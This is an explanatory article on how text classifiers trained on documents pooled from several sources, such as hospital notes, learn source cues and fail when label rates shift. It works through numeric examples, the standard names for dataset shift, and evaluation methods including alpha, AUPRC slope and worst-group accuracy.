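# Robustness of text classifiers to changes in the mix of training data sources

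## What goes wrong when a classifier learns from pooled sources?

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories. Examples include spam filters and software that a hospital might use to search its notes for patients with a history of drug abuse. To build a classifier, people label a few hundred or a few thousand example documents, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. The rule should also work on unlabelled documents, provided they resemble the labelled ones.

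That condition is harder to meet when the examples come from several sources, such as two hospitals or three websites. Writing style differs between sources, and the proportion of positive examples (documents that belong to the target category) may differ too. A classifier can then score well by identifying a document's source and predicting the label from that. If the proportions later change, these predictions become unreliable. Ding (2024), in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, calls this problem confounding by provenance, where provenance means the source of a document. By convention, Z stands for the source, Y for the label and X for the text.

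### From words to a prediction

Training procedures work on numbers, so each document first has to become a list of numbers, called its features. The simplest such list is a word-presence vector. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, for example, the vector has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word occurs in the document and 0 if it does not. The vector does not record word order or how many times each word occurs.

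An embedding is a shorter list of numbers produced by a neural network already trained on a great deal of text. The individual numbers have no plain meaning, but documents that mean similar things get similar lists. "Drunk" and "intoxicated" get similar embeddings, whereas a word-presence vector treats them as unrelated. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tried both kinds of feature on the same hospital notes in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. Their embeddings had 384 numbers each and came from Sentence-BERT, a 2019 network designed for comparing sentences.

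Logistic regression is the standard simple way to get from features to a label. It gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and squeezes the total into a probability:

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The sum in the exponent is the logarithm of the odds, so a word with a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of a positive label whenever it appears. Training picks the weights that make the labels in the training set as probable as possible, regardless of why a word goes with a label.

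Fine-tuning is the neural-network counterpart. It starts from a network such as BERT, which Google researchers trained to fill in hidden words across a large body of ordinary text and published in 2018. The user adds one output layer for the new categories and continues training on the labelled documents, which changes the network's internal weights as well as those of the new layer. The general knowledge from the first stage lets a fine-tuned network do well with few labels. BERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, but much of the early evidence on pooled sources comes from it.

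### Why people pool sources

Labels for clinical text are hard to obtain. Someone has to read and label each note, privacy rules keep most clinical notes away from crowdsourced labellers, and labels made for one task are rarely useful for another. In *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, Spasic and Nenadic (2020) reviewed 110 studies published between 2015 and August 2018 and found that most trained on hundreds or thousands of documents, with the smallest collections containing about 40. Unlabelled text was often plentiful, and one study used only 2,159 of the 24 million items available.

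The same review also found a second difficulty, which is that most of the studies drew their data from the authors' own institution. Only nine used two institutions, and only three used three. Hospitals differ in the format and style of their notes, and Spasic and Nenadic describe a significant drop in performance as "not uncommon" when a model trained at one institution is used at another. Their review predates language models that can classify a text from a written instruction, so the conditions it describes, under which clinical researchers took up pooling, may not hold today.

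Combining notes from several hospitals provides more labels and a wider range of writing for training, and Ding recommends it for both reasons. But it also adds a variable that a single-hospital training set does not have, which is the hospital each note came from.

### Three arrows

A small diagram, which Ding adapted from earlier work by Landeiro and Culotta, shows how that variable does its damage.

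```
source (Z)  --1-->  text (X)
source (Z)  --2-->  label (Y)
text (X)    --3-->  label (Y)
```

Arrow 1 means that the source affects the wording. One hospital's template may open every note with a header that the other hospital never uses, or people at the two sites may speak different dialects. Arrow 2 means that the source is associated with the label rate, as when one hospital's notes contain more positives than the other's. Arrow 3, the only desired one, is the prediction from text to label.

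Arrows 1 and 2 together link the header to the label indirectly. The header indicates the hospital, and the hospital is associated with a label rate, so the header predicts the label. Training treats the header the same way as the word "heroin". Both appear more often in positive notes, so both get a positive weight, and the model ends up predicting the label partly from the source.

Statisticians call a variable in Z's position a confounder, because it influences both the predictor and the outcome. Ding and colleagues give the example of age, which raises the risk of both chronic kidney disease and death. Estimates of how much kidney disease adds to mortality therefore have to account for age. The term is used more loosely in text classification, where the aim is to predict labels rather than estimate a causal effect.

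Arrow 2, in particular, may have nothing to do with patients. Ding and colleagues worked with 4,405 passages on patients' social history, 2,528 from the University of Washington Medical Center and 1,877 from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Annotators found current or past drug abuse in 41.1% of the Washington passages and 19.8% of the MIMIC ones. Ding and colleagues think this gap more likely comes from how the corpus's makers chose the notes than from a real difference in drug abuse between the two places. The Washington notes came from chronic pain patients. The makers also picked 71% of the training passages by active learning, in which an algorithm selects the documents that people label next, and they used it to raise the share of risk factors such as substance use.

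A classifier that relies on the Washington style of note-writing has therefore partly learned how some researchers selected their sample, and a new clinic will not repeat that selection.

### The two-hospital example

Ding supplies a set of invented counts that makes the failure easy to follow.

| | Notes in training | Positive in training | Notes in deployment | Positive in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
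| Hospital A | 200 | 20 (10%) | 120 | 60 (50%) |
| Hospital B | 600 | 300 (50%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |

The two hospitals have swapped label rates, which is a severe case of confounding shift. Hospital A's share of the notes has also risen from 25% to 60%. The overall positive rate has only fallen from 40% in training to 34% in deployment, so someone who watched that figure alone would see little to worry about.

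Suppose a classifier has learned nothing except the source, and gives every note from B a higher score than every note from A. One way to grade it is by how often a randomly drawn positive note scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half.

In training, 300 of the 320 positives come from B, and 180 of the 480 negatives come from A. The positive note ranks higher when it comes from B and the negative one comes from A, which happens with probability 300/320 × 180/480, or about 35%. Both notes come from the same hospital about 61% of the time, and these ties count as half, adding about 30%. The total is about 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the classifier appears to have some skill even though it uses no medical information.

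In deployment, only 8 of the 68 positives come from B, and 60 of the 132 negatives come from A. The share of pairs in which the positive scores higher than the negative falls to about 5%. Half-credit for ties adds 23%, for a total of about 29%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Coming from B is now evidence that a text is negative, but the classifier still treats it as evidence that the text is positive.

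Suppose a logistic regression's only feature is a header that appears in every note from B and in none from A. In the training data, the odds of a positive label are 20 to 180, or one to nine, at A and even at B. The fitted weight on the header is therefore the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.2, which means the header multiplies the odds by nine. With the deployment counts, the correct weight would be about −2.2, so the header should instead divide the odds by nine. Real classifiers also use medical wording, and the source distorts what they learn from it.

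Suppose a note's medical content triples the odds of a positive label at either hospital. A model that perfectly combines this content with the note's source, based on the training data, gives the note a 25% chance of being positive if it comes from A and a 75% chance if it comes from B. In deployment the correct figures are 75% for A and 25% for B, so the model predicts the less likely label at both hospitals even though it weighs the medical content correctly.

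The usual check would not catch this, because developers normally test on a random part of the pooled data, which has the same label rates within each hospital as the rest. The header is therefore as useful in the test as it was in training. Ding points out that predictions based on the source may well be correct within the dataset. By the same calculation as before, using the Washington and MIMIC counts, a score based only on the source would rank a random positive above a random negative about 62% of the time on the real notes.

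### Where researchers noticed it

One of the first clear cases came from dementia research. In *Crossing the “Cookie Theft” Corpus Chasm*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to detect Alzheimer's dementia from transcripts of people describing the "Cookie Theft" picture from a standard language examination. Their main corpus, ADReSS, had only 108 training transcripts, half from patients and half from healthy people, so they added transcripts from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, a survey that has followed people who finished high school in 1957. It supplied 839 transcripts from participants they considered healthy based on their scores on a word-naming test and their answer to a question about mental illness.

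This is an extreme version of arrow 2. In ADReSS half the speakers have dementia, and in the added Wisconsin transcripts none do. From these counts, a score based only on the corpus would rank a random dementia transcript above a random healthy one about 97% of the time in the pooled training set. Guo and colleagues recognised the risk that a model could come close to its training objective by calling every Wisconsin transcript healthy.

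Guo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict whether a transcript came from the ADReSS or Wisconsin corpus, alongside the diagnosis. Speakers in both corpora described the same picture, and the researchers had removed the examiner's words and the ums and ahs from the Wisconsin transcripts. An informal look at the wording had shown no systematic difference. Even so, the model identified the corpus of the ADReSS test transcripts perfectly in nine of ten runs, and with about 98% accuracy in the tenth. That result is weak evidence on its own, because the test set contained no Wisconsin transcripts and a model that always answered "ADReSS" would have scored perfectly. A later run on held-out transcripts from both corpora also gave perfect accuracy, which showed that the model could tell them apart. The researchers could not say which cues it had used.

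The experiment shows that a model can identify a transcript's source, but not how much a model trained only on the diagnosis would rely on it, because the researchers trained this one to identify the source. With the Wisconsin healthy speakers added, and with errors on the rarer dementia class weighted more heavily in training, mean accuracy on the ADReSS test set rose from 79.8% to 82.1%. The probability of ranking a random patient above a random healthy speaker rose from 88.3% to 92.3%. Every test transcript came from the same corpus, so recognising the corpus could not have produced that gain. Pooling can improve a classifier while also exposing it to a confounder, which is why the rest of the literature looks for ways to keep the added data without letting the classifier use the source as a cue.

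Howell and co-workers encountered the same problem in 2021 in notes that may record goals-of-care discussions, in which clinicians and seriously ill patients agree on the goals of treatment. According to Ding and colleagues, the notes came from different services within a single institution. The "source" in confounding by provenance can therefore be a department within one hospital, if it has its own writing habits and its own rate of positives.

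Radiologists had run into a very similar problem with images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well neural networks carried over to outside hospitals, and found that performance varied. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks built during the pandemic to detect COVID-19 did well on held-out images from their own dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on images from another. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts, but models they trained on one showed the same kind of gap.

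A drop in performance on outside data could have other causes, such as sicker patients or different equipment, so it is only suggestive evidence. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* examines the mechanism more directly. The researchers removed the known cues to the data source one by one, including large age differences between the patient groups and artefacts from low-resolution files, and they cropped the images to the lungs. The networks still used cues to the source to separate COVID-19 from pneumonia, so removing the cues that people can think of may leave many others. One possible explanation is that a hospital keeps a particular X-ray machine in its COVID-19 ward, and the machine leaves a recognisable signature on every image.

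### A model that moved without trouble

A clinical classifier does not necessarily fail when it is moved to a new hospital. In *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a clinical version of BERT to identify the procedures recorded in heart surgeons' operative notes. They trained it only on notes from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus, then ran it unchanged on notes from two satellite hospitals, Hillcrest and Fairview.

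On the common procedures, the classifier reached an F1 score (which combines the share of its positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives it finds) of 0.886 at the main campus, 0.887 at Hillcrest and 0.924 at Fairview. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between the sites. The mix of operations differed, with coronary bypass surgery making up 35% of cases at the main campus and about 46% at the satellites. Some surgeons work only at the satellites, so the notes were not all written by the same people.

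This case was easier than the two-hospital example for several reasons. All three hospitals belong to one health system and report to the same registry. Before training, the researchers deleted names, addresses and uninformative sections, which removed some of the most obvious clues to the source. A change from 35% to 46% is also much smaller than one from 10% to 50%. The satellite hospitals had too few of the rare procedures to test the classifier on them.

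The most important difference is that the training data came from one campus. Arrow 2 requires at least two sources with different label rates, so this model could not learn that one hospital's style goes with more bypass operations. If Lee and colleagues had pooled the three campuses for training, the gap in bypass rates would have made each hospital's style somewhat predictive, and using it would have improved the model's score on a test at the same three campuses with the same rates.

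## What exactly can change at deployment?

In the two-hospital example, the label rates, the hospitals' shares of the notes and the overall positive rate all changed at once. A classifier can cope well with one of these changes and badly with another, so it helps to take them apart. The probability of drawing a note with source z, label y and text x is a product of three terms:

P(x, y, z) = P(z) × P(y | z) × P(x | y, z)

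P(z) is the share of notes that come from hospital z. P(y | z) is the label rate at that hospital, such as the 10% of A's training notes that are positive. P(x | y, z) describes the language of notes with label y from hospital z, such as how often a positive note from A has exactly the text x. Any of the three can change while the other two stay the same.

### Five changes

P(Z) changes if hospital A takes over some clinics or hospital B sends fewer notes. The share of notes from each hospital changes, but each hospital still treats the same kinds of patients and writes about them in the same way.

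In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) named a change in P(Y|Z) confounding shift. Their example uses gender in place of the source. Suppose that, because of how the data was collected, 90% of the women and 50% of the men in a training set of Twitter users smoke. A classifier then learns to treat words that women use more often as signs of smoking. If only 10% of the women among the new users smoke, those words cause errors. They expect such shifts because labels are expensive, so training sets are small and can contain correlations that the wider population lacks. Real correlations also change over time, as when a topic associated with one political affiliation later becomes associated with the opposite one.

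*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "provenance shift" when Z is a data source. In one example, a site's label rate falls when it stops sending hand-picked notes, like those from Washington, and sends its ordinary notes instead.

P(Y), the overall positive rate, is the average of the label rates weighted by the proportions, so it can change when either changes, but it can also stay the same when both do. If A's share rises to 60% and both label rates stay the same, the overall rate falls from 40% to 26%. If the hospitals instead swap both label rates and sizes, so that A supplies 75% of the notes, the overall rate stays at 40%.

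The language of a source, P(X|Y,Z), changes when the same kind of patient gets a different kind of note, for instance after a hospital introduces a new template.

Finally, deployment may include a source that supplied no training notes. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, calls this attribute generalization and describes it as harder than other shifts but more common in real data. The training data contain no information about how a new Hospital C writes its notes or what share of them are positive. If C uses the same records software as B, its notes carry B's header, and a classifier that relies on the header will apply B's label rate to them.

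### How the standard names fit

Several of these changes had names long before researchers worried about pooled text. Amos Storkey covers them in the opening chapter of *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela.

| Name | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | Nothing in particular |
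| Source component shift, in its simplest form | P(Z) | P(X,Y\|Z) |
| Confounding shift | P(Y\|Z) | Usually P(X\|Y,Z), by assumption |

The swap of label rates meets the definition of concept drift, although that name wrongly suggests that the definition of drug abuse has changed. Half the notes with B's header are positive in training and only 10% in deployment, so P(Y|X) changes, which rules out covariate shift. The swap isn't label shift either, because P(X|Y) also changes. Among positive notes, 94% carry the header in training and 12% in deployment.

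A change in the proportions alone is source component shift, but it also fits one of the older terms, depending on the classifier's features. If the features include the header, the change is a covariate shift, because a note with given features is as likely to be positive as before. If the features contain no trace of the hospital, it is a label shift, because the positive rate falls to 26% while positive notes look the same as before.

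Researchers use the names inconsistently, so it helps to check the formula each time. Landeiro and Culotta use "concept drift" for a changed P(Y|X) in their introduction and for a changed P(Y) a few pages later. Tan and colleagues say that label shift leaves P(Y|X) fixed, whereas the usual definition fixes P(X|Y). If P(Y|X) were fixed, the positive rate could change only if the texts changed, which is covariate shift.

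"Subpopulation shift" has the widest range of meanings. Tan and colleagues use it only for a change in P(Z). Yang and colleagues allow a subpopulation to be a combination of source and label, such as the positive notes from A, so under their definition a swap of label rates is also a subpopulation shift. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also models different forms of shift as changes in the proportions of such subgroups.

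### The best prediction for a new mix

Most of the work on this problem assumes that P(X|Y,Z), the distribution of text given its label and source, stays fixed. Hospital A may send more notes, or a larger share of them may be positive, but its positive notes still read as they did in training. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption explicitly and gives a short derivation of the best possible prediction under it.

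The probability of a label, given the text, is a sum over the sources the text might have come from:

P_new(y | x) = Σ_z P_new(y, z | x)

Bayes' rule turns each term around. The denominator, P_new(x), is the same for both labels, so it can wait until the end, when the two results have to add up to one:

P_new(y, z | x) ∝ P_new(x | y, z) × P_new(y, z)

If the language is fixed, the training version of P(x | y, z) can replace the new one:

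P_new(y | x) ∝ Σ_z P(x | y, z) × P_new(y, z)

The only term that depends on deployment is P_new(y, z), the proportions of the four groups (positive and negative notes from each hospital). Sun and colleagues describe this as ordinary label shift, where the expanded label is the pair of label and source. A developer who has only unlabelled notes from deployment would first have to estimate the four proportions.

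This example reuses the note whose medical content triples the odds of a positive label, and assumes that its wording is equally common at both hospitals once the label is known. If the source is visible and the note comes from A, only A's term in the sum is above zero. In training, positive notes from A make up 2.5% of the total and negative ones 22.5%, so the odds of a positive label are 3 × 0.025 to 0.225, a probability of 0.25. If the source is hidden, the terms for both hospitals are added, and the odds are 3 × 0.40 to 0.60, a probability of 0.67. The table repeats the calculation for the deployment counts, and for a deployment in which A grows to 60% of the notes but both hospitals' label rates stay the same.

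| | Correct probability at A, source visible | Correct probability at B, source visible | Correct probability, source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Label rates swap and A grows | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Only A grows | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

A trained model's predictions stay as in the first row until someone retrains or corrects it. After the swap, a source-aware model is wrong by 50 percentage points at both hospitals, while a source-blind model is only 6 points too high. When only A grows, the source-aware model is exactly right and the source-blind model is about 15 points too high. Neither using the source nor ignoring it is safe against both changes.

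The errors are very unequal here, so a developer who expects label rates to change could reasonably hide the source from the model. Hiding it causes errors even when nothing changes, because 0.67 is correct only as an average over the two hospitals. It overstates the chance by 42 percentage points at A and understates it by 8 at B. The source-blind model's error after A grows is fairly harmless. Correcting it multiplies every note's odds by the same factor, which doesn't change the order of the notes, so the error doesn't affect someone who only wants to read the most suspicious notes first.

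Yang and colleagues split a prediction into factors for the label-specific content, the attribute (here the source) and the overall label rate. For a note from B in training, these factors are 3, 1.5 and 0.67, which multiply to odds of about 3, or a probability of 0.75. The source factor of 1.5 is the share of positive notes that come from B (94%) divided by the share of negative notes that do (62.5%). When A grows, the source factor rises to 2.85 and the overall label odds fall to 0.35. These changes cancel, so the source-aware model still works. After the swap, the source factor is 0.22 and the overall label odds are 0.52, so the predicted odds for the same note fall to about one third.

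Several formal results hold P(Y) fixed. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers only shifts that preserve P(Y), because a change in the overall rate affects a model's error even when the source plays no part. Tan and colleagues prove that a model whose output does not respond to the source has the same expected error however P(Y|Z) changes, as long as P(Y) stays fixed. In the two-hospital swap, P(Y) falls from 40% to 34%, and this fall accounts for all of the source-blind model's 6-point error.

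Text usually gives only partial evidence of its source. Tan and colleagues show that, for features that reflect only the source, a prediction amounts to estimating how likely each source is and averaging the sources' label rates, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a note's style makes hospital B 80% likely. If 50% of B's training notes and 10% of the other hospital's are positive, the note has a 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% chance of being positive. If those rates are swapped at deployment, the correct figure is 18%, so a classifier that still predicts 42% is wrong even if it identifies the hospital as well as before.

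A larger training set of the same kind would not solve this. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies families of settings in which P(Y) and P(X|Y,Z) are fixed and only the link between the label Y and the source-like variable Z differs. It constructs a case in which the best model for one setting does worse in another than guessing without looking at the inputs. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) gives a theorem about algorithms that see only texts and labels from one setting. For any such algorithm, there is a family in which some predictor reaches 90% accuracy in every setting, yet the algorithm does no better than a coin toss in at least one. To avoid this, the algorithm needs extra knowledge, such as a record of where each training document came from.

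### Where the language does not stay fixed

The assumption that P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed is most natural when the label comes before the text. For example, a patient uses drugs, and a clinician then writes about it. Veitch and colleagues call this the anti-causal direction, because the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. In their contrasting case, a classifier predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful. There the text comes first and causes the votes, so there is less reason to expect P(X|Y,Z) to stay fixed.

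Even for clinical notes, it can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose B replaces its records software and the header disappears. The label rates stay the same, but a model that relies on the header now treats B's notes as A's, and gives the wording above a probability of 0.25 when 0.75 is correct. A source-blind model would be unaffected. But a new template can also change the medical wording. If every note at B gains a printed question about illicit drug use, those words no longer separate positive notes from negative ones, and hiding the source from the model does not help.

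A change in annotation rules is worse, because reweighting the four groups cannot correct for it. In the Washington and MIMIC notes, past drug abuse counts as positive. A clinic that wants to find only current users would count a patient who gave up heroin ten years ago as negative. The share of positive labels falls, which may look like confounding shift, but some notes in the old positive group now belong in the negative one, and identifying them requires new labels.

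A source may also begin to serve different patients. In Tan and colleagues' example about goals-of-care discussions, one hospital source opens a new wing for intensive care planning and its label rate rises, which they treat as a change in P(Y|Z). The wing would probably also bring staff and patients whose conversations produce different text, which would change P(X|Y,Z) too. Treating the wing as a separate source would preserve, for the older notes, the assumption that P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed, but the wing would then be a source the classifier had not seen in training.

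The same doubt applies to the example of a site that stops sending hand-picked notes. If researchers select notes by label alone, the notes with each label are still a random sample of that label's usual language. But researchers also chose the Washington notes by the kind of patient and by the text. A negative note about a chronic pain patient, with its long list of opioid prescriptions, may look quite different from a negative note from a general clinic. Moving from the hand-picked notes to ordinary ones would therefore probably change the language within each label as well as the label rate.

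Many experiments cannot detect such failures because they create the shift by subsampling, keeping more positives from one source and fewer from the other. Each group then contributes a random sample of its own notes, so P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed. Landeiro and Culotta also train on earlier texts and test on later ones, where language and label rates can change together, which gives better evidence about deployment. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to help when the text changes in ways that the groups do not capture, and that no single adaptation method works under every shift.

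Invariant risk minimisation, a training method, assumes instead that useful relationships stay the same across training environments while spurious ones vary. It seeks a representation of the text on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, 2026). The two hospitals violate this assumption if each serves as an environment, because the same wording means 25% at A and 75% at B. No classifier that uses only the wording is best at both, but one that also uses the header is, and nothing in the method would rule it out. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* avoids this problem by building environments that differ in the strength of the spurious link.

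### Is the link between source and label spurious?

Researchers often call the link between source and label spurious, but they mean different things by the word. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 287 publications and found four standards in use, sometimes more than one in the same paper. The most common, in 44% of the publications, was that a model should use only correlations that generalise to unseen data. The others were that the correlations should be relevant to the task (36%), should not be harmful (28%), and should be ones a human would use (18%).

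Under the first standard, whether a link is spurious depends on what happens after training. *Nuisances via Negativa* defines a spurious correlation this way, as one that changes across settings such as time and location. Landeiro and Culotta accept the implication that the words women use are "rightly predictive" of smoking if women smoke as often in the new data as they did in the training data.

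Sun and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping such information. Even an accurate test for a rare disease produces many false alarms, so a doctor interpreting a positive result should consider how common the disease is among similar patients. If a text reveals which population a patient belongs to, the label rate in that population is useful in the same way. In their experiments on coloured digits and chest X-rays, models that ignored this information performed steadily as the link changed, but models that adjusted to the new link performed better.

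The same counts can therefore require opposite decisions. If B has a 50% label rate because it runs an addiction clinic, its header is good evidence about the next patient, but if researchers sought out positive notes there, the header reflects how they selected notes. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the training data alone, and has to find out how the notes were chosen and whether the gap is likely to last. Veitch and colleagues similarly leave it to each analyst to judge what is spurious for a particular use.

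They define a special case called a purely spurious association. In this case, once the source is known, the part of the text that the source does not influence contains all of the text's information about the label. The header fits this definition because it adds no information about the label once the hospital is known. It can still improve predictions by revealing the hospital to a model that cannot otherwise identify it, as long as each hospital's label rates stay the same.

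The choice of hospital matters less when the text is clearer. If the wording is three times as likely in a positive note as in a negative one, changing the hospital moves the correct probability from 0.25 to 0.75. If the wording is a hundred times as likely, the probability moves only from 0.92 to 0.99. A classifier that extracts more information from the medical content therefore loses less by ignoring the source.

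Accuracy may not be the only consideration in deciding whether a classifier should use Z. Sun and colleagues note that when Z is a demographic group, equal treatment may rule out using it even if it improves predictions. The choice also depends on what the predictions are for. A clinician who reviews one chart at a time may want predictions to take the hospital's label rate into account, but a health department comparing drug abuse between hospitals does not, because a source-aware model builds the past difference between the hospitals into its estimate of the current one.

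## How is robustness to the change measured?

Researchers simulate the change, because a real deployment usually changes several things at once and a developer observes only one new mix. They take a pool of documents with known labels and sources, and leave some out so that the label rates within each source differ between the training and test sets. They repeat this with many different rates to see how a classifier's performance varies with the size of the shift.

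### Choosing which documents to leave out

Landeiro and Culotta describe each set by a bias b, the positive rate within one of two groups. One of their tasks was to predict from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as Z. In their example, 30% of the men in the training set are New Yorkers, compared with 90% in the test set. In both sets, half the people are men and half are New Yorkers, so only the link between gender and city changes.

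Subsampling changes no labels, but it discards a lot of data. A balanced pool of 100 users has 25 people for each combination of gender and city. For a bias of 90%, men from New York and women from Los Angeles must each make up 45% of the set. With only 25 people in each of those groups, the set can hold at most 55 people, so almost half the pool goes unused.

Landeiro and Culotta measure the size of the shift as the correlation between label and group in the training set minus that in the test set. When label and group are each split evenly, the correlation is 2b − 1. In the example, it is −0.4 in the training set and 0.8 in the test set, so the difference is −1.2. They varied b from 0.1 to 0.9 in both sets, which gives differences from −1.6 to 1.6.

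This measure can give the same value to opposite changes. The difference is 0.4 if the share of New Yorkers among men falls from 90% to 70%, which makes gender a weaker hint about the city, and also if the share falls from 30% to 10%, which makes gender a stronger hint.

### Alpha

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, replace the subtraction with a ratio called alpha:

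α = P(Y = 1 | second source) / P(Y = 1 | first source)

Researchers calculate alpha separately for training and test data. In the two-hospital example, with A as the first source and B as the second, alpha is 50% / 10% = 5 in training and 10% / 50% = 0.2 in the test. An alpha of 1 means that the source gives no information about the label. If alpha changes from 5 in training to 2 in the test, the link between source and label weakens. A change from 5 to 10 strengthens the link, and a change from 5 to 0.2 reverses it. Researchers plot alpha on a logarithmic scale, where 0.2 and 5 are equally far from 1.

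Alpha depends on which label counts as positive. If the negative notes were the target, the training alpha would be 50% / 90%, or 0.56, rather than 5, and so much closer to 1. Alpha also fails when a source has no positives, as with the Wisconsin transcripts in the dementia study, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The experimenter builds a test by choosing the two label rates in training, the share of documents from each source, and the test alpha. In the constrained version, the overall positive rate P(Y) and the shares P(Z) must be the same in the training and test sets. Otherwise, a drop in performance could come from a rarer label or a larger share of a difficult source rather than from the changed link between source and label.

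These constraints determine the test rates. In the two-hospital training data, B supplies 75% of the notes and 40% of all notes are positive. If A's test rate is r and alpha is 0.2, B's rate is 0.2r, and the overall rate must satisfy

0.25 × r + 0.75 × 0.2r = 0.40

The solution is r = 1, so every test note from A has to be positive. No test alpha below 0.2 is possible with these proportions. The unconstrained version, which Ding added later, lets P(Y) and P(Z) vary and can reach the same alpha with less extreme groups:

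| 200 test notes with alpha = 0.2 | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, positive | 50 | 60 |
| Hospital A, negative | 0 | 60 |
| Hospital B, positive | 30 | 8 |
| Hospital B, negative | 120 | 72 |

The unconstrained version allows larger shifts when one source has few positives. It's also more realistic, since hospitals rarely keep contributing the same share of notes. However, the test no longer isolates a single change.

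Even a fairly large corpus cannot supply every combination of source share and test alpha. In their study of backdoor adjustment, Ding and colleagues drew 2,000 training notes and 500 test notes from the Washington and MIMIC data without using any note twice. They tried MIMIC shares from 10% to 90% in steps of 5 percentage points, and test alphas from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.05. Of the 3,417 combinations, 1,287 were feasible. For instance, MIMIC has only 1,877 notes, so it cannot supply 80% of the 2,500 notes.

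### More than two sources or labels

With four hospitals and three diagnoses, a single ratio no longer describes the shift. Tan and colleagues extend alpha to a table with one entry for each label and source, which compares that label's rate in the source with its rate in all the others. Ding instead suggests the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

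D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Here P is a hospital's label distribution in training and Q is its label distribution in the test. For hospital A, whose positive rate rises from 10% to 50%, the divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. For hospital B, whose rate falls from 50% to 10%, it is about 0.51. The two results differ because the measure is not symmetric.

To remedy this, Ding averages the two directions, which gives 0.44 for both hospitals. He calls this the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the usual Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, and it comes to 0.10 here. The difference matters when one set lacks a label. In Ding's hypothetical table, one hospital has no benign tumours in training, so a single benign test case there would make his average infinite, whereas the usual version never exceeds ln 2, about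 0.69. Neither version has a direction, so neither can show whether a hint has become stronger or reversed.

### AUPRC, slope, best case and worst case

Ding scores the classifier at each test alpha by its AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of positive notes that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged notes that are positive. Lowering the threshold for flagging a note raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds. The area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the overall positive rate for random scores.

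A classifier that has learned only to identify a note's source, and so scores every note from B above every note from A, has an AUPRC of about 0.49 on the two-hospital training data, compared with 0.40 for random scores. In deployment, its AUPRC is 0.31, below the 0.34 for random scores.

Ding then fits a straight line to the results:

AUPRC = intercept + β × log₁₀(test alpha)

The coefficient β is the robustness slope, and its absolute value measures robustness. A slope of zero means AUPRC shows no overall trend as alpha changes. In one of Ding's plots, a model trained at alpha = 0.2 has a slope of −0.149, so its AUPRC falls by about 0.15 for each tenfold increase in the test alpha.

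Best-case AUPRC is the score on the plot where the test alpha equals the training alpha, and worst-case AUPRC is the score where the test alpha is the reciprocal of the training alpha. For the model trained at an alpha of 0.2, these test alphas are 0.2 and 5, a 25-fold difference, and the fitted line falls by about 0.21 between them.

Names like "best" case are conventions. A test alpha of 10 would be even harder for this model, and an alpha of 0.1 would probably be easier than the "best" case, because the source would be an even better hint than it was in training. The downward slope reflects this pattern.

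### Worst-group accuracy

Other researchers avoid choosing a mix by scoring each group separately. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, and one of its tasks is to detect toxic comments among 450,000 posted on online articles. It divides the comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight demographic identities and two labels, and reports the lowest accuracy in any group. The split by label matters because two identities could have the same accuracy even if the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about one and misses toxic comments about the other. Average accuracy can hide such errors. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ordinary training had the highest average accuracy on this task but the lowest worst-group accuracy.

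For pooled hospital notes, the groups would be the positive and negative notes from each hospital. If the language in each group stays fixed, accuracy on any new mix is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. Neither AUPRC nor its slope gives such a lower bound. However, worst-group accuracy depends on a chosen threshold and can be very noisy. Hospital B has only eight positive notes in the unconstrained test set above, so a single error changes that group's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

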